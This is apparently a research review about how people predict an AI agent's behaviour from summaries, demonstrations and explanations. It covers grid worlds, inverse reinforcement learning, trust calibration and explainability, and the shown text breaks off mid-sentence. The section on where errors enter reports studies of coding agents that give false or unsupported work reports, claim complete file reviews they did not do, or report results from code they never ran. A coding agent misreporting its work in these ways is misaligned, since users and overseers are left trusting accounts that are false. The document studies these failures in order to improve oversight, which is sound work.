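# How people extrapolate from summaries and explanations of an agent's behaviour

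## What a reader does with a summary of an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in a sequence of situations, such as a robot arm on a factory line, a program that plays Pong, or a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. People who rely on an agent see very little of what it does. They watch a demonstration, read a success rate, or get a few paragraphs at the end of a job, and from that they form expectations about cases they have not seen. A summary is any such partial account of behaviour, a reader is the person who sees it, and an extrapolation is the reader's inference from the cases shown to the cases not shown.

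In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) say that people need to extrapolate well when they choose between competing agents, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to give it. Nobody can examine every situation an agent might face in advance. A self-driving car may meet a child chasing a ball or a bursting tyre on the next car, and even an experienced driver may never have considered either. Knowing how the system works inside does not solve the problem, because people are poor at simulating a system in their heads to predict what it will do. They also tend to think about situations in different terms from those the software uses.

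### A small grid world

Suppose an agent stands on a five-by-five grid of tiles, one blue and the rest grey. It has five possible actions: move up, down, left or right, or stop. A state is a situation in which the agent must act, here the map together with the agent's position. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. For a single map, one could print the whole policy by marking each of the 25 tiles with an arrow or a stop sign.

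A reward function assigns a number to what happens, say 100 points for stopping on the blue tile and 0 for anything else. Designers use it to compute or train a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually with a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. With a factor of 0.95, 100 points are worth about 90 now if they are two moves away and about 77 if they are five moves away. The best policy therefore takes a shortest route to the blue tile and stops there.

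*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes a study with people that used a larger world of this kind. Each map had nine by nine tiles in five colours, with each colour worth 100, 10, 0, −10 or −100 points. Five colours can fill 81 tiles in more than $10^{56}$ ways, so printing the policy for every map is impossible even in a world this simple.

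### Where the errors enter

What the agent does, what the summary shows and what the reader concludes can all come apart.

A summary is unfaithful if it misstates the behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to fix missing-table errors in a database. The agent added code to set up the tables and falsely wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every chunk of database code that began with a comment, and all of them did. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The faithfulness of a report is separate from the quality of the work, since an agent can fail and report the failure accurately, or succeed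 and misdescribe what it did.

A summary that contains nothing false may still be a poor guide to the agent's other behaviour if its cases are unrepresentative. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. It stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its objective favours efficiency or distance from other cars, so a passenger could watch hours of such driving and learn nothing about how it will merge in traffic.

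The two errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, which is unfaithful. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap. A report of this second kind may contain no false sentence, but a reader will still assume that the agent read everything it was asked to read.

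Readers can extrapolate wrongly even from an accurate, carefully chosen summary. Lage and colleagues showed people a selection of moves from the nine-by-nine world and asked them to predict nine more. They told participants that the agent navigates by tile colour alone, but some still explained its behaviour by position. One wrote that it seemed to be "trying to get to the center of the screen". On average, participants predicted 37 to 38% of the moves correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

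The right repair depends on the error. Better examples won't correct a false claim in a report, and a reader who misunderstands what the agent responds to gains little from an accurate report.

### Kinds of summary

Research on robots and game-playing agents mostly summarises behaviour with selected demonstrations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presented an algorithm that searches recordings of an agent for critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. People who saw its selections judged the agents' capabilities more accurately than people who saw baseline summaries. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gave one group of participants a much shorter summary, telling them only that a Pong-playing policy "wins in 95% of cases".

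With language models, the summary is often text that the model itself wrote. One kind is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. For example, a model might explain that it turned down a loan application because the applicant's income was too low, and the reader will then expect it to approve the same applicant with a higher income. Another kind is reasoning text, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, such as the arithmetic before the total in a word problem. Smyth and colleagues note from earlier work that reasoning text can leave out what actually drove the answer.

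A work report is an agent's account of what it did and checked during a task, like the message about the database tables. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a coding agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the agent had never run the version it delivered. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also rely on the plan an agent writes before it starts work, treating it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

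### Two goals that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a reader sees two demonstrations on the five-by-five map, with the blue tile in the centre. In one, the agent starts at the left end of the middle row, moves right twice and stops. In the other, it starts at the top of the middle column, moves down twice and stops. Both runs end on that tile, so "it seeks blue" and "it seeks the centre" explain them equally well.

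Suppose the blue tile is now at the right-hand end of the middle row and the agent is in the fourth column, one step short of it. If the agent seeks blue, it goes right, and if it seeks the centre, it goes left. A reader with the wrong idea therefore predicts the opposite of what happens. Some cases take longer to expose the mistake. From the left end of the same row, both ideas predict two moves to the right, and their predictions differ only once the agent reaches the centre tile.

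More footage of the old map would not help, because on that map the two goals lead to the same moves from all 25 starting tiles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that if two reward functions induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the demonstrations leads to the same outcome in use, so someone who will only ever encounter maps with a blue centre can safely hold either belief.

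*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) provides terms for this. Given a true goal and a proxy for it, a map is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. The paper applies these terms to the maps an agent trains on, but they fit a reader's examples equally well. Both demonstrations above come from a non-distinguishing map.

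Trained agents sometimes follow the less obvious rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Someone who had watched only the training runs would have had good reason to expect it to go to the cheese. In another game, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was during training. Like a reader of a summary, the researchers had to work out which rule the agent was following. It might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and they needed further experiments before they favoured "move right".

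### Choosing the examples

Lage and colleagues write the choice of demonstrations as an optimisation problem, which in slightly tidied notation is

$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's real policy, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all state-action pairs that demonstrate it. The summary $T$ contains $k$ of those pairs. $M$ is a model of the reader, a procedure that takes the pairs in $T$ and fills in an action for every other state. The reconstructed policy is $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$, and $\rho$ measures how similar it is to the real one. The task is to pick the $k$ pairs from which $M$ would reconstruct the policy most closely. Many methods show short runs instead of single pairs. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes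 such a summary as $k$ trajectories, each with $l$ consecutive states and the actions taken in them.

The choice of the measure $\rho$ matters. It can count the unseen states in which the reconstructed policy picks the right action, or compare how much reward the two policies collect. In a simulator of HIV treatment, Lage and colleagues found a reconstruction that got few of the actions right but still came close to the real policy in reward. A passenger who wants to know whether the car is about to brake needs the first measure, the count of correct actions.

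The larger assumption is $M$, because the best summary for one kind of reader can be a bad one for another. Suppose a reader sees one example from the map with the blue tile at the end of the row, in which the agent is in the fourth column and moves right. A reader who is considering only the two goals can rule out the centre and predict what the agent will do in every other state, including those on other maps. A reader who copies the action seen on the most similar tile would predict "right" everywhere, and needs more examples from across the map to learn where the agent turns and stops.

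Lage and colleagues measured the effect with two simulated readers, one that infers the agent's goal (inverse reinforcement learning, IRL) and one that copies actions from similar states (imitation learning, IL). For the grid-world summaries they later showed to people, the goal-inferring reader correctly predicted 91% of the remaining actions from the summary made for it and 20% from the other. The copying reader predicted 63% from its own summary and 24% from the other. They chose those summaries because they showed the pattern, so the gaps are probably larger than usual, but averages over 75 runs in three domains mostly went the same way. Whether a summary is optimal therefore depends on how its reader is assumed to extrapolate. How real people fill in the missing states has to be tested, and Huang and colleagues concluded from their 2017 driving study that it needed more research.

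### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

A wrong extrapolation causes harm when someone acts on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds the capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, which later work calls undertrust. *CRiDiT* (2026) expresses the same idea as a signed gap, $\Delta_t = \mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$, between estimates of the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness at time $t$. A gap above a threshold $\tau$ counts as overtrust and a gap below $-\tau$ as undertrust, and a lower threshold suits riskier settings.

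When predicting what an agent will do in particular cases, a reader over-trusts it by expecting it to act correctly where it does not, and under-trusts it by expecting a mistake it does not make. A reader is well calibrated if about 90% of the predictions they make with 90% confidence turn out right.

Confidence that is well calibrated on average can still be of little use. If an agent acts correctly in 95 of 100 states, a reader who knows this figure and is 95% confident about each state is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which five to worry about. The reader lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust that varies with the particular function in use and the current situation.

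This limits how much a score can help someone decide whether to deploy an agent. In Huang and colleagues' 2018 study, two driving policies crashed about equally often in simulation, once per 700 time steps and once per 640. But the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle, and a buyer could not have known this from the two figures. Under-trust at this stage means forgoing a system that works. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

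Someone supervising an agent has to judge when to look closely at its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent delivered code with a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, and in 34 of those 43 cases rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence was only slightly higher among people who resolved the defect (4.30) than among those who did not (4.12). Participants often extrapolated from a passing check, which served as a summary of the agent's work, to requirements it did not cover.

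People can fail to override an agent when they should, or override it unnecessarily. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. In the Pong study, almost half of the participants who had watched the policy act correctly in critical states still chose to take control in a similar one.

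Overriding an agent does not prove that a person distrusts it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and other factors affect whether one leads to the other. For example, an operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. To find out what a reader has concluded from a summary, researchers therefore have to ask the reader to predict what the agent will do, as well as observe whether the reader takes control.

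## Inferring the agent's goal or matching similar cases

A reader who extrapolates from a few cases can infer the agent's goal, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or copy its actions from similar states, as in imitation learning (IL). *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with a family recipe for tomato soup. A beginner copies each step, but a cook who knows the purpose of each step can still make the soup when the ingredients differ a little.

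Engineers use both approaches to train robots. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a more generalisable alternative to behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that learns a policy directly from demonstrations.

Inferring goals and matching similar cases also both have roots in psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled how people understand each other as "inverse planning", in which an observer asks what beliefs and desires would have produced the actions. Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory holds that people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember, and Lage and colleagues cite it as the reason for their choice of copying model. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with imitation in an experiment on learning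 by observation, and the results favoured IRL. People who read summaries of an agent's behaviour have varied more in which of the two methods they use.

### Working back to a goal

Imagine six tiles in two rows of three, a layout adapted from an example by Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The exit is at the top left, the tile beside it is grey, and the other four are white. The agent pays 1 point for each white tile it stands on and 5 for the grey one, including the tile it starts from. From the top right, the short way out crosses the grey tile and costs 6. The long way, down and along the bottom row, costs 4, so the agent takes the long way. (Discounting would change the numbers slightly and is left out here.)

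A reader knows the map but not the reward weights, and sees one run from the bottom right: left, left, up. The agent exited as soon as it could, so white tiles are not attractive. It could have gone through the grey tile in the same number of moves and did not, so grey is no better than white. Together, these inferences give $w_{\text{grey}} \le w_{\text{white}} \le 0$. But a penalty of only 2 points for the grey tile would explain this run equally well. An agent with that penalty would cross the tile when starting from the top right, so the reader cannot yet predict which way the agent will go from there.

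In a run from the top right, the agent takes a path with three extra white tiles to avoid one grey tile, so $w_{\text{grey}} \le 3w_{\text{white}}$. Every pair of weights that satisfies this, except two zeros, leads to the same choices everywhere on the map, so this run is enough to predict them.

Brown and Niekum call the set of reward functions under which a policy is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as tile colours, a result from Ng and Russell describes the set by a list of inequalities:

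$$w^\top\left(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0 .$$

Each combination of a state $s$, an optimal action $a$ and an alternative $b$ gives one inequality. The vector $\mu_\pi^{(s,a)}$ contains the expected amount of each feature that the agent collects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Going down from the top right collects four white tiles and no grey ones, and going left collects one of each. The difference gives $3w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{grey}} \ge 0$, which is the condition above.

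A demonstration supplies only the inequalities for the states it passes through. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), uses this to find a small set of demonstrations that together supply all the inequalities. It computes the feature counts for the agent's policy, lists the inequalities and drops any that follow from the others. Then it repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most missing inequalities until all are covered. On the six tiles, it would pick only the demonstration from the top right.

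SCOT is designed to teach weights that lead the learner to an equally good policy, rather than the exact weights, since infinitely many would explain any policy. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes was designed to shrink the volume of the remaining set of weights. Brown and Niekum point out that this fails when the demonstrations contain two equally good actions from the same state. The two resulting inequalities flatten the set to zero volume, so the method stops even though many different weights still fit.

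Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a demanding model of how people infer an agent's goal. It assumes that the reader compares each move with every alternative and trusts that the agent never makes mistakes. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) disputes the first assumption. Its method chooses demonstrations based on the alternatives a person is likely to have in mind, whereas standard IRL considers every path that departs from the demonstration by one initial action.

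Maximum-entropy IRL drops the assumption that the agent never errs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who do not always take the best one. It gives a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

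where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. For an agent at the top right that considers only the two direct ways out, rewards of −4 and −6 give the long way a probability of about 88%.

The method adjusts the weights until the predicted paths have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths meet this condition, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. Suppose the agent took the long way on nine runs out of ten. The fitted weights must then satisfy $3w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{grey}} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This holds for $w_{\text{white}} = -1$ and $w_{\text{grey}} = -5.2$, but also for −2 and −8.2. Both pairs give the same prediction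 for this starting tile, so the fit does not single out one reward function.

### Spreading known actions to similar states

The copying reader of Lage and colleagues uses a Gaussian random field, a method that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty introduced in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. It treats every state as a point in a network and joins each pair by a link whose strength $v$ measures their similarity. For each possible action, a state in the summary scores 1 if the agent took that action there and 0 if it did not. Every other state gets the average of the scores of the states it is linked to, weighted by similarity. The unseen states also influence each other, so the method solves for all of them at once:

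$$\hat{\pi}_U = -L_{UU}^{-1}\, L_{UT}\, \hat{\pi}_T .$$

$T$ stands for the states in the summary and $U$ for the rest. $L$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each state's total similarity on the diagonal and the negated pairwise similarities elsewhere. The method predicts the action with the highest score, without using a goal or reward.

To apply this to the six tiles, the reader needs a measure of similarity. Suppose it compares each tile's colour and what lies above, below, left and right of it (a colour, the exit or the edge of the map). The similarity of two tiles is the number of these five features that match. Lage and colleagues gave their copying reader the same sort of information in the grid world, but computed similarity with a more flexible function.

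After the run from the bottom right, the reader has seen the whole bottom row, and only the top-right tile and the grey tile are unknown. Let $a$ and $g$ be their scores for "left". The top-right tile has two matches with the bottom right (where the agent went left), one with the bottom middle (left), one with the bottom left (up) and two with the grey tile. The grey tile has no match with the bottom right and one each with the other two bottom tiles. This gives

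$$a = \frac{2 + 1 + 0 + 2g}{6}, \qquad g = \frac{0 + 1 + 0 + 2a}{4},$$

and therefore $a = 0.7$ and $g = 0.6$. The reader expects "left" on both tiles, which is correct on the grey tile and wrong at the top right.

If the same copying reader sees the run from the top right, the one SCOT would choose, only the grey tile remains unknown. It most resembles the top-right tile, where the agent went down, so "down" scores 0.5, while "left" and "up" score 0.25 each. The reader therefore expects an agent one step from the exit to turn away from it. A reader who inferred the agent's goal from the same run would predict every tile correctly.

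Lage and colleagues used a different procedure to choose examples for the copying reader. At each step, it tries every remaining state-action pair, recomputes the reader's predictions, and keeps the pair that leaves the fewest mistakes on unseen states. The designer can count these mistakes, knowing what the agent would do in those states.

### People as inexact goal inferrers

Huang and colleagues were early to use a model of human inference to choose robot demonstrations for people. They assumed that people infer goals, but imprecisely. Their simulated car traded off five features: distance to another car, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its destination. In their model, a person starts with many candidate weightings $\theta$ of these features and updates the probability of each weighting after observing each trajectory $\xi$.

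An observer who makes exact inferences rules out every candidate goal for which the observed trajectory is not perfectly optimal. The algorithm designed for such an observer chose a single driving scene, because each candidate goal would have produced an at least slightly different trajectory in it. A person watching a video could hardly see differences that small.

The alternatives allow some distance $d$ between what the car did and what it would have done under candidate $\theta$. A reader with a cut-off keeps the candidate only if $d \le \tau$. A probabilistic reader keeps every candidate and gives the observed trajectory a likelihood proportional to $e^{-\lambda d}$ under each. The distance could be a difference in reward, a physical distance on the road, or whether both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car. The two rules are equivalent for the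 strategy-based distance, which leaves five inexact models.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen under one model and then saw six new traffic scenes. For each scene, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

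Examples chosen for a reader with a cut-off on physical distance worked best, beating those chosen for a reader who infers exactly (p = 0.025). The other inexact models did little better than exact inference. The researchers picked the winner from five after seeing the scores, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence for it. Reward-based distance did worst, though the differences between distances fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). This result matters because the probabilistic reader with a reward-based distance is mathematically equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, the model that Lage and colleagues and Ibs and colleagues later used.

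The number of examples people saw made no difference (r = 0.03), but seeing the relevant strategy helped. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge ahead. In scenes where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Someone who inferred the car's goal exactly would not make this mistake, since one example of merging ahead can be enough to work out when the car would merge behind.

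Huang and colleagues then compared scenes chosen by their best model with eight randomly chosen scenes. The model's scenes did better, but not significantly (p = 0.23). With extra examples added to cover every strategy, the model's scenes did significantly better than random scenes (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Adding examples to the random scenes to cover every strategy did not significantly improve on random scenes alone.

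The coverage result suggests that participants were partly matching cases. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, tested this on the same responses with a hybrid model. The model estimates how likely a trajectory is in two ways, from goal inference and from similar scenes seen before, and uses the lower estimate. Someone who reasoned this way would expect a manoeuvre only if it made sense for the goal and they had seen the car do something similar. The hybrid's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.40 to 0.61, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for goal inference alone and 0.40 for similarity alone. Huang built the hybrid to explain the coverage effect in this same dataset, so it needs to be tested on new data.

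In another simulation in the thesis, teaching became much less effective when the simulated reader ignored acceleration or turning. When the reader ignored acceleration, the ranking of the example sets resembled the ranking for real participants, who had watched the car on video and may not have noticed how hard it braked.

### Lage and colleagues: two tasks, different readers

Lage and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone infers goals. They first built summaries for each of two simulated readers in three domains, then gave every summary to both readers. One domain was the nine-by-nine world of coloured tiles. The second was a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet, walled in on three sides, and a ghost that always moves towards the player. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment whose state is six biomarkers and in which the agent decides at each step whether to give each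 of two drugs.

With a suitable summary, the goal-inferring reader predicted more actions correctly than the copying reader in the grid world, where the reward depends only on tile colour, which fits the model's assumptions exactly. The copying reader did better in Pac-Man and the HIV task. A summary matched to the reader usually helped, but in Pac-Man the goal-inferring reader did about as well with the copying reader's summary as with its own.

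The study with people used the grid world and the HIV task. The team left out Pac-Man because participants would bring their own ideas about the game, and disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers. Each of the 147 participants saw one summary for one task, made three practice predictions and nine that counted, and then described how they had decided.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of similarity matching, such as choosing "based on the similarity of the blood tests levels", and only one person described anything like goal inference. Accuracy was 0.45 with the summary built for copying and 0.33 with the one built for goal inference (p < 0.001). In the grid world, 27% described goal inference, 15% described similarity matching, and the other answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy in the grid world was about the same with either summary.

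The simulated readers' scores on the same nine questions show how far people were from either model.

| Task | Summary built for | Simulated copying reader | Simulated goal-inferring reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment (guessing: 0.25) | Copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV treatment | Goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid world (guessing: 0.20) | Copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
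| Grid world | Goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the grid world, the 20 people who described inferring a goal scored 0.66 on average, and the 11 who described matching scored 0.27. Participants wrote these descriptions after the task, and one researcher classified them while a second checked the classifications. Goal inference also did better in the simulations, but the gap between participants may partly reflect who understood the task. Someone who had worked out that the agent heads for blue would naturally describe a goal, while someone who had found no pattern might fall back on comparing colours.

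More surprisingly, the goal inferrers did equally well with either summary, whereas the simulated goal-inferring reader's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when it got the wrong one. The simulated reader has to estimate a weight for each of five colours from the moves it sees. A person can guess from a handful of arrows that the agent is "always working towards a blue square" and then take the simplest path, as one participant reported doing. That guess doesn't need carefully chosen examples, but it can be wrong, as it was for the participants who thought the agent was heading for the centre.

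The HIV result is the best evidence that matching a summary to its readers helps, but the size of the benefit depends on the questions asked. Over all unseen states in that task, the simulated copying reader got 89% right with the summary matched to it and 76% with the mismatched one. On the nine test questions, which the researchers had picked to preserve the contrast between matched and mismatched summaries, it got 67% and 33%. People's improvement on these questions may therefore be larger than it would be across the whole task.

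People also used different features. In the HIV task, some compared the heights of individual bars in the biomarker charts, and others compared the charts' overall shape. Two people who both match similar cases can still make different predictions if they disagree about what counts as similar. Modelling a reader therefore requires estimating what that reader believes, as well as choosing between IL and IRL.

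A designer who cannot tell which kind of reader to expect would be safest with a summary that serves both. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, looked for such summaries in simulations of the same three domains. In the grid world they found none, since each reader did poorly with any summary built for the other. In Pac-Man, a summary made of two-step runs and built for goal inference served the copying reader better than summaries with longer runs. In the HIV task, runs of two or three steps also served copying readers better than runs of four. Some summaries built for copying were also easier for the goal-inferring reader to use than others. These simulations, which included no people, suggest that a designer can sometimes reduce the harm from a wrong guess about the reader, but has to check this separately for each task.

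### A study in which nearly everyone inferred goals

Ibs and colleagues expected people to switch between the strategies depending on how informative the demonstrations were. They asked 17 participants to steer a robot across a seven-by-five map of an unknown planet to a target area, using as little fuel as possible. The appearance of each tile determined how much fuel was needed to cross it, but participants did not know these amounts or which tiles were targets. They learned from five demonstrated routes. In each of 32 trials, they first navigated the map used in the demonstrations and then a rearranged map where each type of tile required the same amount of fuel as before.

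The researchers used the same two models as Lage and colleagues, but judged the models by the routes people took rather than by what people wrote. Maximum-entropy IRL generally matched the participants better on both kinds of map. On the rearranged maps, the copying model was the better match for only 19 of 224 routes.

These results differ from the earlier study's partly because the tasks differ. Lage and colleagues saw widespread matching only in the HIV task. In their grid world, which is much closer to this experiment, more people described inferring a goal than matching, and most described neither clearly. Several explanations for the remaining difference are plausible.

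Ibs and colleagues suggest that people had no reason to copy on the rearranged maps, since copying works badly when the situation differs from the demonstrations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the IRL model also fitted better on the original maps, where the copying model made more suboptimal moves than it did on the rearranged ones.

The number of features could matter too. Of the 19 routes that looked more like copying, 16 came from trials with more than seven tile types. When there are many features, readers may struggle to work out what each is worth and rely on similar cases instead. But the study does not report what share of all 224 routes came from such trials, so the 16 could reflect either a real tendency or a large number of complicated trials. In the HIV task, copying was widespread with only six biomarkers, although each could take many values.

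Lage and colleagues propose familiarity as an explanation, since most people know how to move around a map but few know how to read a blood test. The two tasks also differ in whether a reader can foresee what an action does. Anyone can see where "left" leads, but a participant who did not know how the drugs affected the biomarkers could not plan towards a goal even after guessing it. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes a parallel in other primates, from experiments in which an animal watched a demonstrator use a tool to get a reward from a puzzle box. When the box was opaque and hid how the tool worked, the animal copied every action it had seen.

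The instructions may matter as much as any of these factors. Participants in the fuel experiment were told that there was a target and that tiles had costs, so they knew most of the goal's structure before the first demonstration. They also had to reach the target themselves, whereas Lage and colleagues asked people to predict someone else's moves. The Gaussian random field, a model of copying, fit poorly, but this does not rule out copying in general, because the model uses only a tile and its neighbours and a person may compare whole maps.

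Neither study varied familiarity, the number of features and knowledge of the actions' effects separately, so it is unclear which of them leads people to match similar cases. Designers can most safely assume that people infer goals when they can see where actions lead and have a short list of things the agent might want, and are more likely to match cases when they cannot. The hybrid model from the driving study suggests that many people do some of both.

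### How much an ideal observer could predict

All the readers discussed so far work from a handful of examples. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer with unlimited data and perfect reasoning could predict about an agent in a new environment. This observer knows the agent's goal but not its model of how the world works, which may differ from the real world in ways that have never affected the agent's behaviour.

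The analysis rests on several assumptions. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision there, including the utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is also aware of the change that creates the new environment.

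Now suppose someone intervenes to fix a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ in context $c$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{m\,p}{p+q} \;>\; \frac{m^* p^* + q^*}{p^*+q^*} .$$

Here $m$ is the average utility observed under decision $d$ among cases with context $c$ and $Z = z$, $p$ is the share of all cases under $d$ that have both $c$ and $Z = z$, and $q$ is the share of all cases under $d$ in which $Z$ takes another value. The starred letters are the same quantities for $d^*$. The left-hand fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from $d$, given what the observer has seen, and the right-hand fraction is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If there is no context, both denominators equal 1.

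Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The obvious prediction seems to be that the system will choose treatment 1 for them.

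But the observer has no data on how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good, and the agent could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in anywhere from 20% to 80%. The agent's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, measured as the difference between these expected success rates, can therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

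The result depends heavily on how common the new condition was among the observed patients. If 90% of them had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among those patients, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 in at most 55%. The observer could then be certain that the agent would choose treatment 1.

Less favourable assumptions widen the range. In the original example, the lower limit drops from −0.4 to −0.55 if the agent's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong. The limit drops to −0.64 if the agent pursues a proxy that indicates success at least 90% of the time when the patient does well. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's own utility relates to the observed one, behaviour gives no information about the choice. The same is true, however much data there is, if the agent learns that something about blood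 pressure has changed but not how.

These limits apply when the observer has only the agent's behaviour and the stated assumptions. Knowing the causal structure can tighten the bounds. Watching the agent in settings where some of the relevant variables have already been altered can also tighten them, if the agent is grounded in those settings too. For the hospital, a record of the system's decisions for patients who already take the second drug would tighten the bounds more than any number of further cases from the original population.

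## Assuming the agent reasons as the reader would

People can predict what an agent will do without ever having seen it act, by asking what they would do in its place. Psychologists call this projection. As *Position* (2024) notes, Epley and colleagues argued in 2007 that people use what they know about humans in general, or about themselves, as a ready basis for guesses about unfamiliar agents.

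Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of how people read explanations. In the model, a reader without an explanation expects the AI to decide as the reader would. A reader given an explanation compares it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shifts towards the answer whose explanation it most resembles. The theory concerns image classifiers, which label pictures and do not act in a sequence of situations. But their readers, like readers of an agent's behaviour, have to predict the next decision.

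### How the comparison works

The explanations in the theory are saliency maps, which give each pixel in an image a number from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the classification. Yang, Folke and Shafto computed theirs by covering parts of an image in 1,000 random ways and recording how much probability the classifier gave to its label each time. Pixels that tended to be visible when the probability was high got high values.

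Let $x$ be the image, $c$ a label and $e$ the map. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief that the AI chose $c$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)} .$$

The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is what the reader expected before seeing the map, and this is where projection enters. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ measures how plausible it is that the reader would have offered this map as the reason for choosing $c$. If $e^P_c$ is the map the reader would have drawn for $c$, then

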